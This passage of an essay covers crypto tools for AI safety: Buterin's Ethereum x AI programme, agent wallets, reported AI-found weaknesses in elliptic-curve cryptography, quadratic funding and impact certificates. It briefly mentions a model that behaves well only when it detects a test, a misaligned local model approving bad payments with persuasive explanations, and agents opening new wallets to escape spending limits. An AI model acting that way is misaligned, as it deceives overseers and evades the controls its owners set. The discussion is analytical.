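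Proving how a company trained a model would help more, but it is further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, a proof covering 512 word fragments took about 131 seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion word fragments, so inspectors could only check samples.

A website can use proofs of personhood, such as the passport checks Buterin described in his first d/acc essay, to limit each person to one account, which stops an AI from creating a million voters. These proofs do not show that an account's owner wrote a particular message, because people can lend or sell their accounts to an AI.

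### Buterin's programme for Ethereum and AI

In early 2026 Buterin published a programme for combining Ethereum with AI. According to *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he was replying to a suggestion that he "work on AGI". He objected that this usually means doing something that somebody else would do two months later anyway, and he wanted to choose a direction instead. For a good future, he said, people must not permanently lose power to AI or to other people, and the world must not "blow up".

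His first proposal was to make AI more private. People would run models on their own devices where possible, and otherwise pay to use a company's model without letting the company link their requests. For example, many customers could deposit money in one smart contract. Each request would carry a zero-knowledge proof that the sender had credit left, without revealing which deposit was theirs.

This would protect a patient or a journalist, but it conflicts with one of the main ways companies look for misuse. Someone planning an attack can split the work into ten questions that each look harmless, and a company that cannot link them may miss the pattern. The company would also struggle to ban the customer afterwards.

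Buterin also wanted Ethereum to let AI agents with different owners pay one another, post security deposits and settle disputes. Otherwise, he reasoned, only agents inside a single large company could easily work together. His programme includes ERC-8004, a standard for identifying agents. Its registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. One gives each agent an entry that describes what it does and how to contact it, another stores customers' ratings of the agent, and a third is for independent checks, such as a proof that the agent used a certain model.

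Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004, so an operator can abandon one with bad ratings and start again, or create many agents that give each other good ratings. The entry also need not say who is legally responsible for the agent. Registration therefore does little to help trace a dishonest operator, though it helps honest ones build a reputation.

The third proposal revives the old crypto ideal of verifying everything oneself, which Buterin admits was never practical because people would not read all the code. He now expects a model on the user's own device to audit smart contracts and check each payment before the user approves it. This reduces dependence on websites and companies but makes the user depend on the model. If the model is misaligned, it can approve a bad payment and give a convincing explanation.

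Finally, he expected AI to help with voting systems and prediction markets that demand more attention than people can give. The programme does more to meet his first condition than his second, because it would give people more control over the AI they use but would not stop a company from building a dangerous superintelligence.

### Agents with their own money

Bankless' *AI's Safety Net Is Fraying* presents the programme as a substitute for failing corporate safeguards. David Christopher wrote it in response to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which he says found that the model behaved well when it detected a test. He did not expect governments to step in, so he wanted limits that users could impose themselves. His best example is giving an agent its own wallet. A user who puts in $50 can lose only $50, whereas an agent with bank account access might spend much more.

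That protects the user's money, but it does not change how the agent behaves and would not detect the test-dependent behaviour that worried Christopher. He also concedes that applying Ethereum's tools to AI safety is still "a hobbyist craft".

Readers of Buterin's 2016 essay raised the opposing worry on LessWrong, that a payment system open to any software is also open to agents that nobody supervises. A spending limit applies only to the wallet the agent's owner funded, and the agent can create another and keep what it earns there. Identity checks would make such agents easier to stop but would also remove the open access that draws many people to blockchains.

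### What AI has broken so far

RSA, one of the oldest encryption methods still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 2020 researchers did this for an 829-bit number, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. Modern RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the best publicly known method, breaking a 2,048-bit key takes roughly a billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit key.

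On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical result on how a quantum computer might attack lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new "post-quantum" standards. Cryptographers designed these standards to withstand quantum computers. The result appeared in four papers, according to *Q&A* (Sandle, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the results have no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". The research does not affect RSA, and the US standards agency NIST remains confident in the new standards.

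Governments were reacting to other discoveries, which the companies have not published. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed, and that he advised people to assume the problem covered both RSA and elliptic curves.

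Elliptic-curve cryptography protects most web traffic and most crypto wallets. A key's owner picks a secret number, uses it to calculate a point on a curve, and publishes the point. This calculation is easy, but recovering the number from the point should be infeasible.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers what the companies found from the NSA's guidance, which flags the common 256-bit curves but accepts two larger ones and does not flag RSA. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also expects the attack to work on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would not be urgent without progress in building quantum computers. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each type, so a curve missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure.

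Later reporting supports Valsorda on the main point. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) relays a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness does involve elliptic curves. The newspaper could not establish how serious the weakness was, and one of its sources said that only a weaker version seemed exposed. The Ethereum Foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure. No company or agency has said the same of secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses.

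*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes a rumour that would fit these facts. Cryptographers measure security in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. A curve with an *N*-bit key is supposed to give *N*/2 bits of security, but the rumoured attack would leave only *N*/3. A 256-bit curve would fall from 128 bits to about 85, making an attack almost nine trillion times easier. Cook thinks the attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would keep 128 bits, which might explain why the NSA still accepts one. Nobody has confirmed the rumour or published such an attack.

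### What this means for blockchains

A broken signature would be worse for a blockchain than for a bank, because anyone who can work out a wallet's secret number can spend its coins, and no bank can reverse the payment. Many Bitcoin addresses hide the public key until the owner first spends from them, which gives some protection. But *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) cites an estimate that about 6.26 million bitcoin, or 31% of the supply, are at addresses whose public keys are already visible.

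Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned in October that AI might break this cryptography "in the worst case in months not years". Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the cryptography had weakened. Buterin advised people not to rush to move their funds. Lindell's statement matched the public evidence at the time, but Drake's warning has held up better. In December, Drake told people with less than $10 million that they did not need to act yet and should beware of scams. If each key costs about $100 million to break, thieves will target the largest wallets first.

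Blockchains may not finish upgrading before the risk becomes serious. Drake expects that to happen in 2027 or 2028, while Ethereum's upgrades are due in mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026). Bitcoin's proposal was still a draft in October. Upgrading a blockchain is slower than sending a company's customers an update, because users have to agree on new rules and then each owner has to move their coins. Owners who have died or lost their keys cannot do that, so the community would have to choose between leaving their coins for thieves and freezing them, a dispute much like the one over The DAO.

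The weakness also matters for overseeing AI. zkLLM depends on pairing-based cryptography, a family of elliptic-curve methods that the NSA's guidance flags. Somebody who broke it might forge a proof for an answer the model never gave. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions instead, so a weakness in elliptic curves should not affect them. Secure chips are harder to fix, because the manufacturer may have built the signature method into the hardware. A worldwide pause that relied on signed permissions would need a way to replace that method. Otherwise, anyone who could forge the signatures could keep their chips running.

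The discovery is awkward for supporters of open AI because a few companies with closed models found the weakness and told the government before criminals could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks some such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if those companies did not have a large lead. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

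But secrecy has left everyone else guessing about which systems to fix first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details have promised not to reveal them. He fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that cause new failures. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. If it did, and kept quiet to exploit it, the agency left everyone exposed to any other government that found the same flaw.

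## Quadratic funding: letting many small donors steer the money

Blockchain communities have also tried new ways to choose which shared projects to fund. Their best-known method is quadratic funding, a rule for matching donations that rewards a project more for having many donors than for receiving large gifts. Ethereum's supporters have used it for years to fund software and security work, but it has funded very little AI safety work.

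### How the formula works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, designed the rule for a sponsor who has money to give but doesn't know which projects people need. Donors choose the projects, and the sponsor adds to their gifts. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

total = (√gift₁ + √gift₂ + √gift₃ + …)²

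Quadratic funding adds up the square roots of the gifts to a project, then squares the sum to get the project's total. The sponsor pays the difference between that total and the gifts. If four people give $25 each, the square roots add up to 20, so the project gets $400 and the sponsor pays $300 of it. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project gets $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

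Multiplying out the square shows that the match comes from pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their two gifts. Four donors who give $25 each form six pairs, and each pair adds $50, so the match is $300. A hundred donors who give only $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, so the match is $9,900.

### Why it is optimal in theory

Suppose a project would benefit 100 people equally. With ordinary donations, a selfish person gives another dollar only if they get at least a dollar of benefit from it. So donations stop when the next dollar would still bring the group $100 of benefit. Everyone would be better off if they all gave more, but each person would rather let the others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

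Quadratic funding multiplies the effect of small gifts. Once 100 people have given $1 each, an extra cent from any of them raises the project's total by about a dollar. Each person therefore keeps giving as long as the project's next dollar is worth more than a cent to them. A cent each for 100 people is a dollar, so donations stop when the next dollar would be worth exactly a dollar to the group. Less funding would leave worthwhile work undone, and more would pay for work that cost more than it was worth.

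The same reasoning works for unequal gifts. Each donor stops giving when their own benefit from the project's next dollar equals the square root of their gift divided by the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. These fractions add up to one, so the donors' combined benefit from the next dollar is one dollar.

To prove this, Buterin and his co-authors had to assume that donors care only about their own benefit and don't collude, that the organisers can tell donors apart, and that the value of one project doesn't depend on whether another gets funded. They also assumed that society has already dealt with inequality in some other way, since a rich person can more easily give to a favourite project. Finally, they assumed that donors ignore the cost of the match, and that the sponsor pays it however large it gets.

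Because sponsors have limited money, organisers usually set a fixed pool and reduce every match by the same proportion. Buterin and colleagues calculated that if the pool covers only half of what the formula requires, funding for a project with many donors stops when the next dollar would still bring about $2 of benefits. The project is still underfunded, but much less so than under ordinary donations, where funding from 100 equal donors would stop when the next dollar would still bring $100 of benefits.

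### A round with three projects

Suppose three projects each raise $100 and share a matching pool of $5,100. Their matches under the formula total $10,200, so each project gets half its match.

| Project | Gifts | Match under the formula | Share of the $5,100 pool | Share if C's donor poses as 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of $1 | $9,900 | $4,950 | $2,512 |
| B | 4 of $25 | $300 | $150 | $76 |
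| C | 1 of $100 | $0 | $0 | $2,512 |

The last column shows a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many to gain votes or matching funds. C's donor opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each. The formula now calls for $20,100, so A and B lose about half their money even though their own support hasn't changed. If the donor also runs project C, they get the original $100 back too, and the attack takes only the effort of opening the accounts.

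### Defences against fake donors and collusion

Most organisers start by checking identities. Giveth, a donation platform, ran two quadratic rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025. According to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, donors needed a minimum score from Passport, a tool that collects evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. Giveth matched only gifts of more than $1, which made it more expensive to run many fake accounts.

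These checks reduce the damage but don't remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose getting each fake account past the check in the example costs $30. A hundred accounts would cost $3,000 and bring in $2,512, but ten accounts giving $10 each would cost $300 and bring in about $413.

Identity checks also can't stop 100 real people from agreeing to support one another's projects. Giveth therefore used cluster matching, which reduces the match when a project's donors appear closely connected. For a round on privacy, Gitcoin used MACI, an encrypted voting system that makes it hard to buy votes. Barry Whitehat's proposal at Zuzalu relied on the same kind of voting.

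Cluster matching could be a problem for AI safety because the field is small, and many of its donors read the same forums, know each other and sincerely support the same projects. An algorithm might treat their agreement as collusion and reduce their projects' match, while a project that appealed to unrelated groups for worse reasons would keep its full match.

### What crypto communities have funded

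Gitcoin has been the main user of quadratic funding. In June 2026 it reported that its grants programme had distributed over $60 million (Gitcoin, 2026). Giveth ran two rounds in October 2025, and the larger had a $200,000 pool for 55 projects, with a cap of $10,000 per project.

Gitcoin has since moved away from large open rounds. In April 2025 it announced that it would close its main software unit, and its co-founder Kevin Owocki saw no realistic way to make the unit profitable, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* (2025). Mathilda DV.eth proposed replacing the grants programme with d/acc campaigns, which would select their entrants, possibly with help from a council of experts, and pay them as they reached milestones.

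Other groups are still running quadratic rounds. From 23 April to 14 May 2026, Giveth and TheDAO Security Fund held one for projects that protect Ethereum's users. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 donors gave over $315,000 to 134 projects, which shared a pool of 637.4 ether. The organisers had accepted about half of the applications. EtherWorld was a media partner of Giveth, so its praise for the round is less useful than the figures it reports.

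This round is the closest crypto has come to testing quadratic funding for something like AI safety, because security work is also technical and most people never notice when it succeeds. To give experts more influence, the organisers counted gifts from security badge holders four times as much in the matching calculation. Of the 200 badge holders, 172 donated.

The largest match, about 31.2 ether, went to SEAL 911, an emergency response service for people under attack. The Red Guild, which does security education and research, received 27.8 ether, and the investigator ZachXBT received 25.4. These are all plausible choices, but nobody has yet compared them with what an expert panel would have funded with the same money.

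No project could receive more than 5% of the pool, but four of the ten best-funded projects belonged to SEAL. Under the original formula, a group gains nothing by splitting its work into several projects with the same donors. A cap can make splitting worthwhile, because each project gets its own limit. SEAL's projects do different things, so this isn't evidence of manipulation, but a dishonest group could split its work to get around the cap.

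### Quadratic funding for AI safety

The clearest test of quadratic funding in AI safety is EA Community Choice, a round that Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, held in August 2024. The round was open to a wide range of projects connected with effective altruism. An anonymous donor supplied $200,000. Manifund offered half to community members, who each received $100 to $800 to give away, depending on how involved they had been, and used the other half as a quadratic matching pool. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants.

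Manifund's records show matching payments of $99,230 to 54 projects. Eleven of these projects were plainly about AI safety and received $18,940 in total. Most of that went to Act I, which studies what happens when several AI systems and people talk to one another.

| Project | Matching payment |
|---|---|
| Act I, research on groups of AI systems and people | $14,830 |
| MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers | $1,501 |
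| PauseAI, stipends for volunteers in local groups | $703 |
| WhiteBox Research, a fellowship in AI interpretability | $575 |
| Seven other AI safety projects | $1,331 |

The largest payment, $24,628, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley. Much of its work supports AI safety, and counting the full payment would raise the field's total to about $43,600. Among animal welfare groups, Connect For Animals received $14,216 and the New Roots Institute received $10,071. The four largest payments made up 64% of the round's total, so a rule that favours many small donors can still concentrate money on a few popular projects.

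Gitcoin has considered using quadratic funding for other AI-related problems. In its June 2026 post, it argued that the tools it had built for Ethereum could help society cope with lost jobs, false information and monopolies. One supporter suggested quadratic funding for a movement of people displaced by AI. Gitcoin started work on its local jobs platform instead.

### How small these sums are

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has raised £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The total is well over a thousand times what the eleven projects received. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, over 800 applicants competed in its first round. The institute assessed every proposal and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full applications, and 60 received funding.

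A single research group can attract far more money than a quadratic funding round. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). At a spending rate of $30 million a year, Manifund's matching pool would last about a day.

The comparison shows how little funders have tried the method, but it doesn't show that the method picks worse projects. A fair test would give the same list of proposals to a quadratic round and an expert panel, then have other researchers judge the results a few years later without knowing which group chose each project. Funders could run this test cheaply with small grants.

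### Who benefits and who donates

Quadratic funding is harder to justify for AI safety than for Ethereum's software. People who use a wallet or a programming tool know whether it helps them, and many of them can donate to it. A research project that lowers the risk of human extinction benefits billions of people who will never hear of it, as well as people who haven't been born. The formula counts only donors, so if 1,000 people donate for their own benefit, the project gets the amount that would be right if nobody else benefited.

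Donors to AI safety are often trying to help everyone rather than themselves, which creates the opposite error. If 100 donors each care about the benefit to the whole world, the formula counts that same benefit 100 times. With unlimited matching money, it would keep funding the project until the next dollar did only a cent's worth of good. With a fixed pool, it would shift money towards causes with unusually altruistic donors.

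One error leads to too little funding and the other to too much, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The proof that quadratic funding is optimal therefore doesn't apply to AI safety. The method may still work well in practice, but its supporters would need evidence from actual rounds to show that it does.

Another problem is that the ordinary formula lets donors add money to projects they support but not take it away from projects they consider harmful. For example, someone who thinks all frontier AI development should stop may object to training researchers who go on to join AI companies. Buterin and colleagues considered negative contributions, but Buterin's proposal to use them at Gitcoin was unpopular. Manifund was inclined to leave them out because they might cause too much conflict.

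### Can a crowd judge technical work?

Gitcoin's results suggest that donors prefer work they can see. *Mapping Problems to Capital* compared the problems specialists considered important to Ethereum with the projects funded in the October 2025 rounds. Wallets and tools for exploring the blockchain or keeping users safe often came close to the maximum match. Work on scaling Ethereum and developing its core software received very little. Three respected projects for developers each received less than 30% of the maximum.

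The few donors who supported the less visible work gave more on average, but the formula gives much more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. Informed donors are therefore at a disadvantage when a subject is hard to understand. In the privacy round, education attracted more money than the cryptography that private applications depend on. A language model sorted the projects by problem, so some may be in the wrong category, but the same pattern appeared in several areas.

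Much alignment research is even harder for outsiders to assess. A donor can watch a video about AI risk and decide whether it is clear, but to judge a proposal for detecting deception inside a model, they need to know what researchers have already tried and whether the proposed test could tell a real success from a misleading one.

On Manifund, though, some research and training projects attracted more matching money than publicity projects did. A YouTube channel on AI governance received $56 in matching money, a series of alignment videos $331 and the *Doom Debates* podcast $308. WhiteBox's technical fellowship received more than any of these, and Act I received far more. The payments can't show whether Act I's donors had judged its research carefully or already knew the people running it.

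Two of the round's donors published notes on how they chose. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a donor called Arepo found the animal welfare proposals more convincing than those about the long-term future, which were nearly all about AI. He doubted that AI was a special threat, and also suggested that the best AI projects might already have other funding. If so, the round's donors had weaker AI proposals to choose from, however well they chose.

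Arepo also criticised people who gave most of their money to their own projects, which the rules allowed. As far as he could see, a handful of people gave all their money to their own projects, while most gave them none. A donation to one's own project is weak evidence of the project's value, although the quadratic rule doesn't match it unless somebody else donates too.

### Adding experts

Giving experts more weight is the most direct way to account for technical merit, but the fourfold weight in the Ethereum security round was modest. If each of the 172 experts had counted as four ordinary donors, and everyone had given in the same way, the experts would have supplied about 15% of the total weight. That could decide a close contest but could not make up for a lack of support from ordinary donors. With a much larger weight, the experts would mostly decide the results and ordinary donors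 would only advise.

The organisers would also have to decide who counts as an expert. In computer security, people can point to bugs they have found and attacks they have stopped. AI safety researchers disagree about whether current methods have any chance of controlling a superintelligence, so they have no similar record on the problem that worries them most. Experts drawn from AI companies would probably favour different projects from experts chosen by MIRI.

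Experts could instead reject incompetent or dangerous proposals before donors divide the money among the rest. The security round did some of this by turning away nearly half its applicants. For AI safety, I think screening is more promising than expert weighting, because reviewers are more likely to agree that a proposal is bad than to agree on which good one is best.

Quadratic funding also seems better suited to the field's shared services than to its research. Manifund suggested that people support projects based on how much value they had already received from them. People who use LessWrong every week or work in a shared office benefit from these services and are well placed to judge their value. Lightcone's large match is therefore easier to defend than Act I's, whatever the merits of their work.

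### Public choice and private money

Supporters of a more public process have a reasonable complaint about the current system. *USD1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* observes that a few large funds privately distribute most AI safety money. It praises those funds but says small grants get too little attention. Manifund made a similar argument in 2024, saying it suspected that central grantmakers were missing local knowledge.

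Quadratic funding reduces the sponsor's control over which projects win, but the sponsor still chooses the subject and the size of the pool. One fund supplied about 78% of the Ethereum security pool. Manifund's round depended entirely on its anonymous donor, which worried some readers so soon after FTX collapsed. Manifund said the donor was a committed effective altruist and the money had not come from FTX, but grantees had to trust its judgement because they could not check the donor themselves.

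More recent attempts to open up AI safety funding have kept experts in charge. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists three reviewers for the platform's $1 million round in 2026, including Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS. Successful applicants could receive $5,000 to $50,000. Lightcone Infrastructure, which won the largest match in 2024, has since built its own platform, Lightcone Commons. It lets donors rely on evaluators with good track records and split a project's cost.

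The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's money, uses matching to encourage other donors, but at fixed rates. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes rates such as 50 cents, $1 or $3 for every outside dollar. At the $3 rate, a project that receives $100 in gifts gets $300 in matching money, whether the gifts come from one person or a hundred. Donors therefore gain nothing by opening fake accounts, but someone who gives a hundred times as much directs a hundred times as much matching money.

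## Retroactive funding: paying for safety work after it has succeeded

In retroactive funding, a funder waits for results and then pays for the work that proved valuable, whereas donors in quadratic funding choose between projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Two people from AI safety tried retroactive funding in 2015, and Buterin and other Ethereum developers have promoted it since 2021. Neither community has yet used it to pay for much safety work.

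### How an impact certificate works

Few people can work for two years with only the hope of a reward, so many designs add investors. To fund a project, its founder issues an impact certificate, which is a tradable claim to the credit for the work, and sells some or all of it to an investor. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder buys the certificate, and the investor keeps the profit or gives it to charity. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares the arrangement to venture capital.

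Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 20% chance of success. An investor who covers that cost needs a success to pay $50,000 to break even. If the investor has to wait two years and wants a return of 10% a year, the payment has to be $60,500. If there is also only an even chance that the funder will still have money by then, which is a reasonable worry after FTX, it has to be $121,000.

Waiting for projects to succeed doesn't by itself save the funder money. Ten such projects would cost $100,000 in ordinary grants and produce two successes on average, and buying two successes at $50,000 each costs the same. The funder gains if investors choose projects better than it would have. If the projects they choose have a 40% chance of success, the break-even price falls to $25,000, and $100,000 buys four successes.

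Impact Markets, a small team that built one of these marketplaces, also expected to save funders time. A funder who thinks one grantee in ten will succeed has to examine all ten before funding them, but only the successes if it pays afterwards. The team hoped that investors from many countries and professions would find projects that the large foundations never hear about.

### The 2015 impact purchase

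Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact in 2014. In his version, anyone who does something good can create a certificate just by announcing that they own it. The following year, he and Katja Grace offered to buy some. *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) told people to sell only if they would be willing to undo the project's benefits in exchange for the money.

The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) reports that five people made eight submissions, of which the buyers chose two. They paid $600 for half the credit for a blog post on whether donation matching works. They also paid Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Infrastructure, $400 for 3% of the credit for organising parties to celebrate the end of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

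To value the parties, Christiano and Grace estimated that 1,300 people had attended, that each extra guest would lead to $15 of donations, and that Habryka deserved a quarter of the credit. That came to $4,875. They declined to value three submissions, for teaching, mentoring and arranging translations. In two cases, they couldn't easily separate one person's contribution from other people's.

A small resale market appeared in the third round, when The Impact Purchase resold $700 of its old certificates and spent the money on new ones. But the organisers had spent only half their $10,000 before the final round. They also dropped an auction designed to make sellers name honest prices, because it took everyone too much time. The Impact Purchase (2015) told the last sellers to expect evaluations that were "unapologetically arbitrary, rough, and biased".

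### Optimism's rounds and hypercerts

The best-funded version came from Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records them there. In July 2021 its developers published a proposal they had worked on with Buterin, arguing that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful.

A body called the Results Oracle would judge finished projects. *Certificate of impact* describes two ways it could pay. It could send the reward directly to whoever did the work, or guarantee a minimum price for a token linked to the project. The token would let people bet on the oracle's decision in advance, and their bets would help finance the work.

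Optimism has mostly paid projects directly. In the first round, at the end of 2021, just over 20 voters called badge holders divided $1 million among 58 projects. In the third round, which ended in January 2024, more than 600 projects applied, and 146 badge holders divided 30 million of Optimism's tokens, then worth roughly $100 million. A project needed votes from at least 17 badge holders and received the median of the amounts they chose. Nobody could study 600 projects properly, so a project that voters already knew had a much better chance of reaching 17 votes.

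Optimism responded by limiting each round to one kind of work and changing what people voted on. In the fourth round, in mid-2024, badge holders voted on metrics, such as an application's number of transactions or trusted users, and a formula turned their votes into payments. In 2025 they began choosing between complete scoring algorithms. This works reasonably well for software that people use on a blockchain, because the blockchain records each use. Alignment research has no equivalent record, and a funder that counted citations or downloads would mostly be measuring popularity.

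Hypercerts are impact certificates on a blockchain. David Dalrymple, who proposed the Open Agency Architecture, helped design them at Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised data storage. Each hypercert records who did which work and when, and its owner can split it into fractions and sell them.

Gitcoin's *Greenpill Hypercerts Experiment* describes an attempt to use hypercerts for local community groups. The groups created the certificates, but the organisers couldn't find one measure that would fairly compare a meetup in Nairobi with a developers' workshop in Berlin. They concluded, "Minting is not the hard part; evaluation is." Christiano and Grace had the same difficulty in 2015, though they did not use a blockchain.

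### Why a harmful project can have a valuable certificate

The main objection to impact certificates is that their price can't fall below zero. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing 100 units of good or 200 units of harm. On average it does 50 units of harm, so nobody should start it. But its certificate is worth 100 units if the project goes well and nothing if it goes badly, so it is worth 50 units on average. If funders pay $1,000 for each unit of good, investors will value the certificate at $50,000. They could spend $10,000 on the project and expect a profit of $40,000, even if they all know the project is a bad idea.

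Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) set out this problem in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They thought it was especially serious for existential risk, where well-meant work can easily backfire. A team might run a dangerous experiment, draw attention to information that helps attackers, or intensify the race between AI companies.

Ordinary grants have a milder form of the problem, because a bad project needs only one funder who likes it. A certificate's price depends on the most enthusiastic buyer who might appear at any time in the future, including after some reckless projects have succeeded by luck and look wise. Careful funders can refuse to buy, but they can't bring the price down much.

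The problem may be worse for AI. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* who was designing certificate markets expected current designs to make alignment harder on balance. Much AI progress consists of knowledge and software that everyone can use, so a market that rewards freely shared benefits would probably also reward faster AI development.

### Proposed remedies

Impact Markets wanted funders to pay for no more good than a reasonable person would have expected when the project began. In the example, the expected result was 50 units of harm, so the funder would pay nothing even if the project turned out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that every funder would follow such a rule, because "you should buy impact that you like" is much simpler. Hindsight also makes the rule harder to apply, since people tend to think that a gamble that succeeded was always a good one.

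Some commenters on the post suggested requiring collateral, which participants would lose if a funder later decided that the project had done harm. In the example, collateral above $80,000 would deter the project by making it unprofitable for investors. But a collateral requirement would also exclude honest researchers who don't have the money.

Others preferred insurance. Before starting, the founder would buy a policy covering the full cost of any harm. At $1,000 a unit, the insurer would expect to pay out $100,000 on the example project, so the premium would far exceed the certificate's value. Insurers could specialise in judging these risks, as they do for ships and factories. But they would need a trusted panel to decide how much harm had occurred, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

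Short selling, in which people profit when a price falls, doesn't help. Ofer's example was a harmful project with a 10% chance of a lucky result worth $1 million. Its certificate is worth $100,000 on average, because the price reflects what funders are expected to pay, not how much good the project is expected to do. Anyone who bet on a lower price would lose money on average.

The remaining safeguard is to have somebody in charge. Impact Markets ran its marketplace on an ordinary server, where it could delete certificates, cap their value or shut everything down. The team also argued that research prizes have the same flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Ofer replied that there was no large retroactive funding for existential risk yet, so a successful market would create an incentive that hardly existed before. He also pointed out that the team had written about eventually moving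 to a blockchain. He and Cotton-Barratt were particularly worried about decentralised markets, because nobody could control or close them. Decentralisation makes a certificate market attractive to many people in crypto, but it would remove the market's most practical safeguard.

### The forecasting trial

The most informative test of retroactive funding was a 2023 trial that Scott Alexander and Manifund ran for forecasting projects rather than AI safety. They promised at least $20,000 in payments six months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports that investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, which five judges then valued at $21,125 in total. The organisers raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125, but only three of the 18 projects made money for their investors.

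The investors often misjudged what the funders would want. They put $8,000 into subsidising prediction markets, more than into any other project, but the judges struggled to see why it was useful. Nobody invested in a news site based on forecasts, but its creator built it anyway and the judges valued it at $6,000. The greatest success was a university course on rationality. Its investor bought the whole certificate from the teacher for $300 and received $7,500, so the teacher got no share of the gain.

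One project was itself an impact market that used hypercerts to fund investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it low values and the fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, recommended $50,000, so the median was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future, which certificates are supposed to spare them from doing. Alexander let the investors keep their certificates and offer them to him again later, for up to $10,000.

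Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. A Manifund organiser quoted by Astral Codex Ten might have given it a 6. The trial had a single buyer with a small budget, so it didn't resemble a market much, and it doesn't show that a larger one would fail. But it doesn't support the central hope that investors will choose better than grantmakers.

### Certificates and scores for AI safety

Manifund had already tried certificates in 2023, when it let people sell shares in their entries to Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Manifund lists 12 entries. None of the winners used the platform, which had not arranged an official partnership in time.

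In the more ambitious 2024 round of Alexander's grants programme, projects he didn't fund directly could look for investors, and five funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, agreed to consider buying the successful ones a year later. Manifund estimated their combined spending at $5–33 million a year. The funders promised to treat a finished project like a grant application that was certain to succeed. According to *Impact market*, Alexander expected to send AI safety proposals to the market more often than other proposals, because he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest.

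The investors were therefore left with the harder decisions, mostly about projects that a grantmaker had just declined to fund. They put about $50,000 in total into 12 projects, while 33 projects received $1.35 million in direct grants. When few investors came forward, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed themselves, but some found the shares and auctions extremely confusing.

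Afterwards Manifund said it was less excited about certificates and hadn't found a case where they improved funding decisions. In another Manifund round, for projects connected with a prediction market site, the best work had received no investment, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have done just as well.

Impact Markets narrowed its platform to AI safety in 2023 and later renamed it GiveWiki. The platform rewarded participants with reputation. Donors recorded their past gifts, and evaluators scored the projects afterwards. Donors who had given early or generously to successful projects gained higher scores, and the platform recommended the projects its highest-scoring donors were supporting. Impact Markets planned to introduce tradable credits only later, if it could solve the legal problems.

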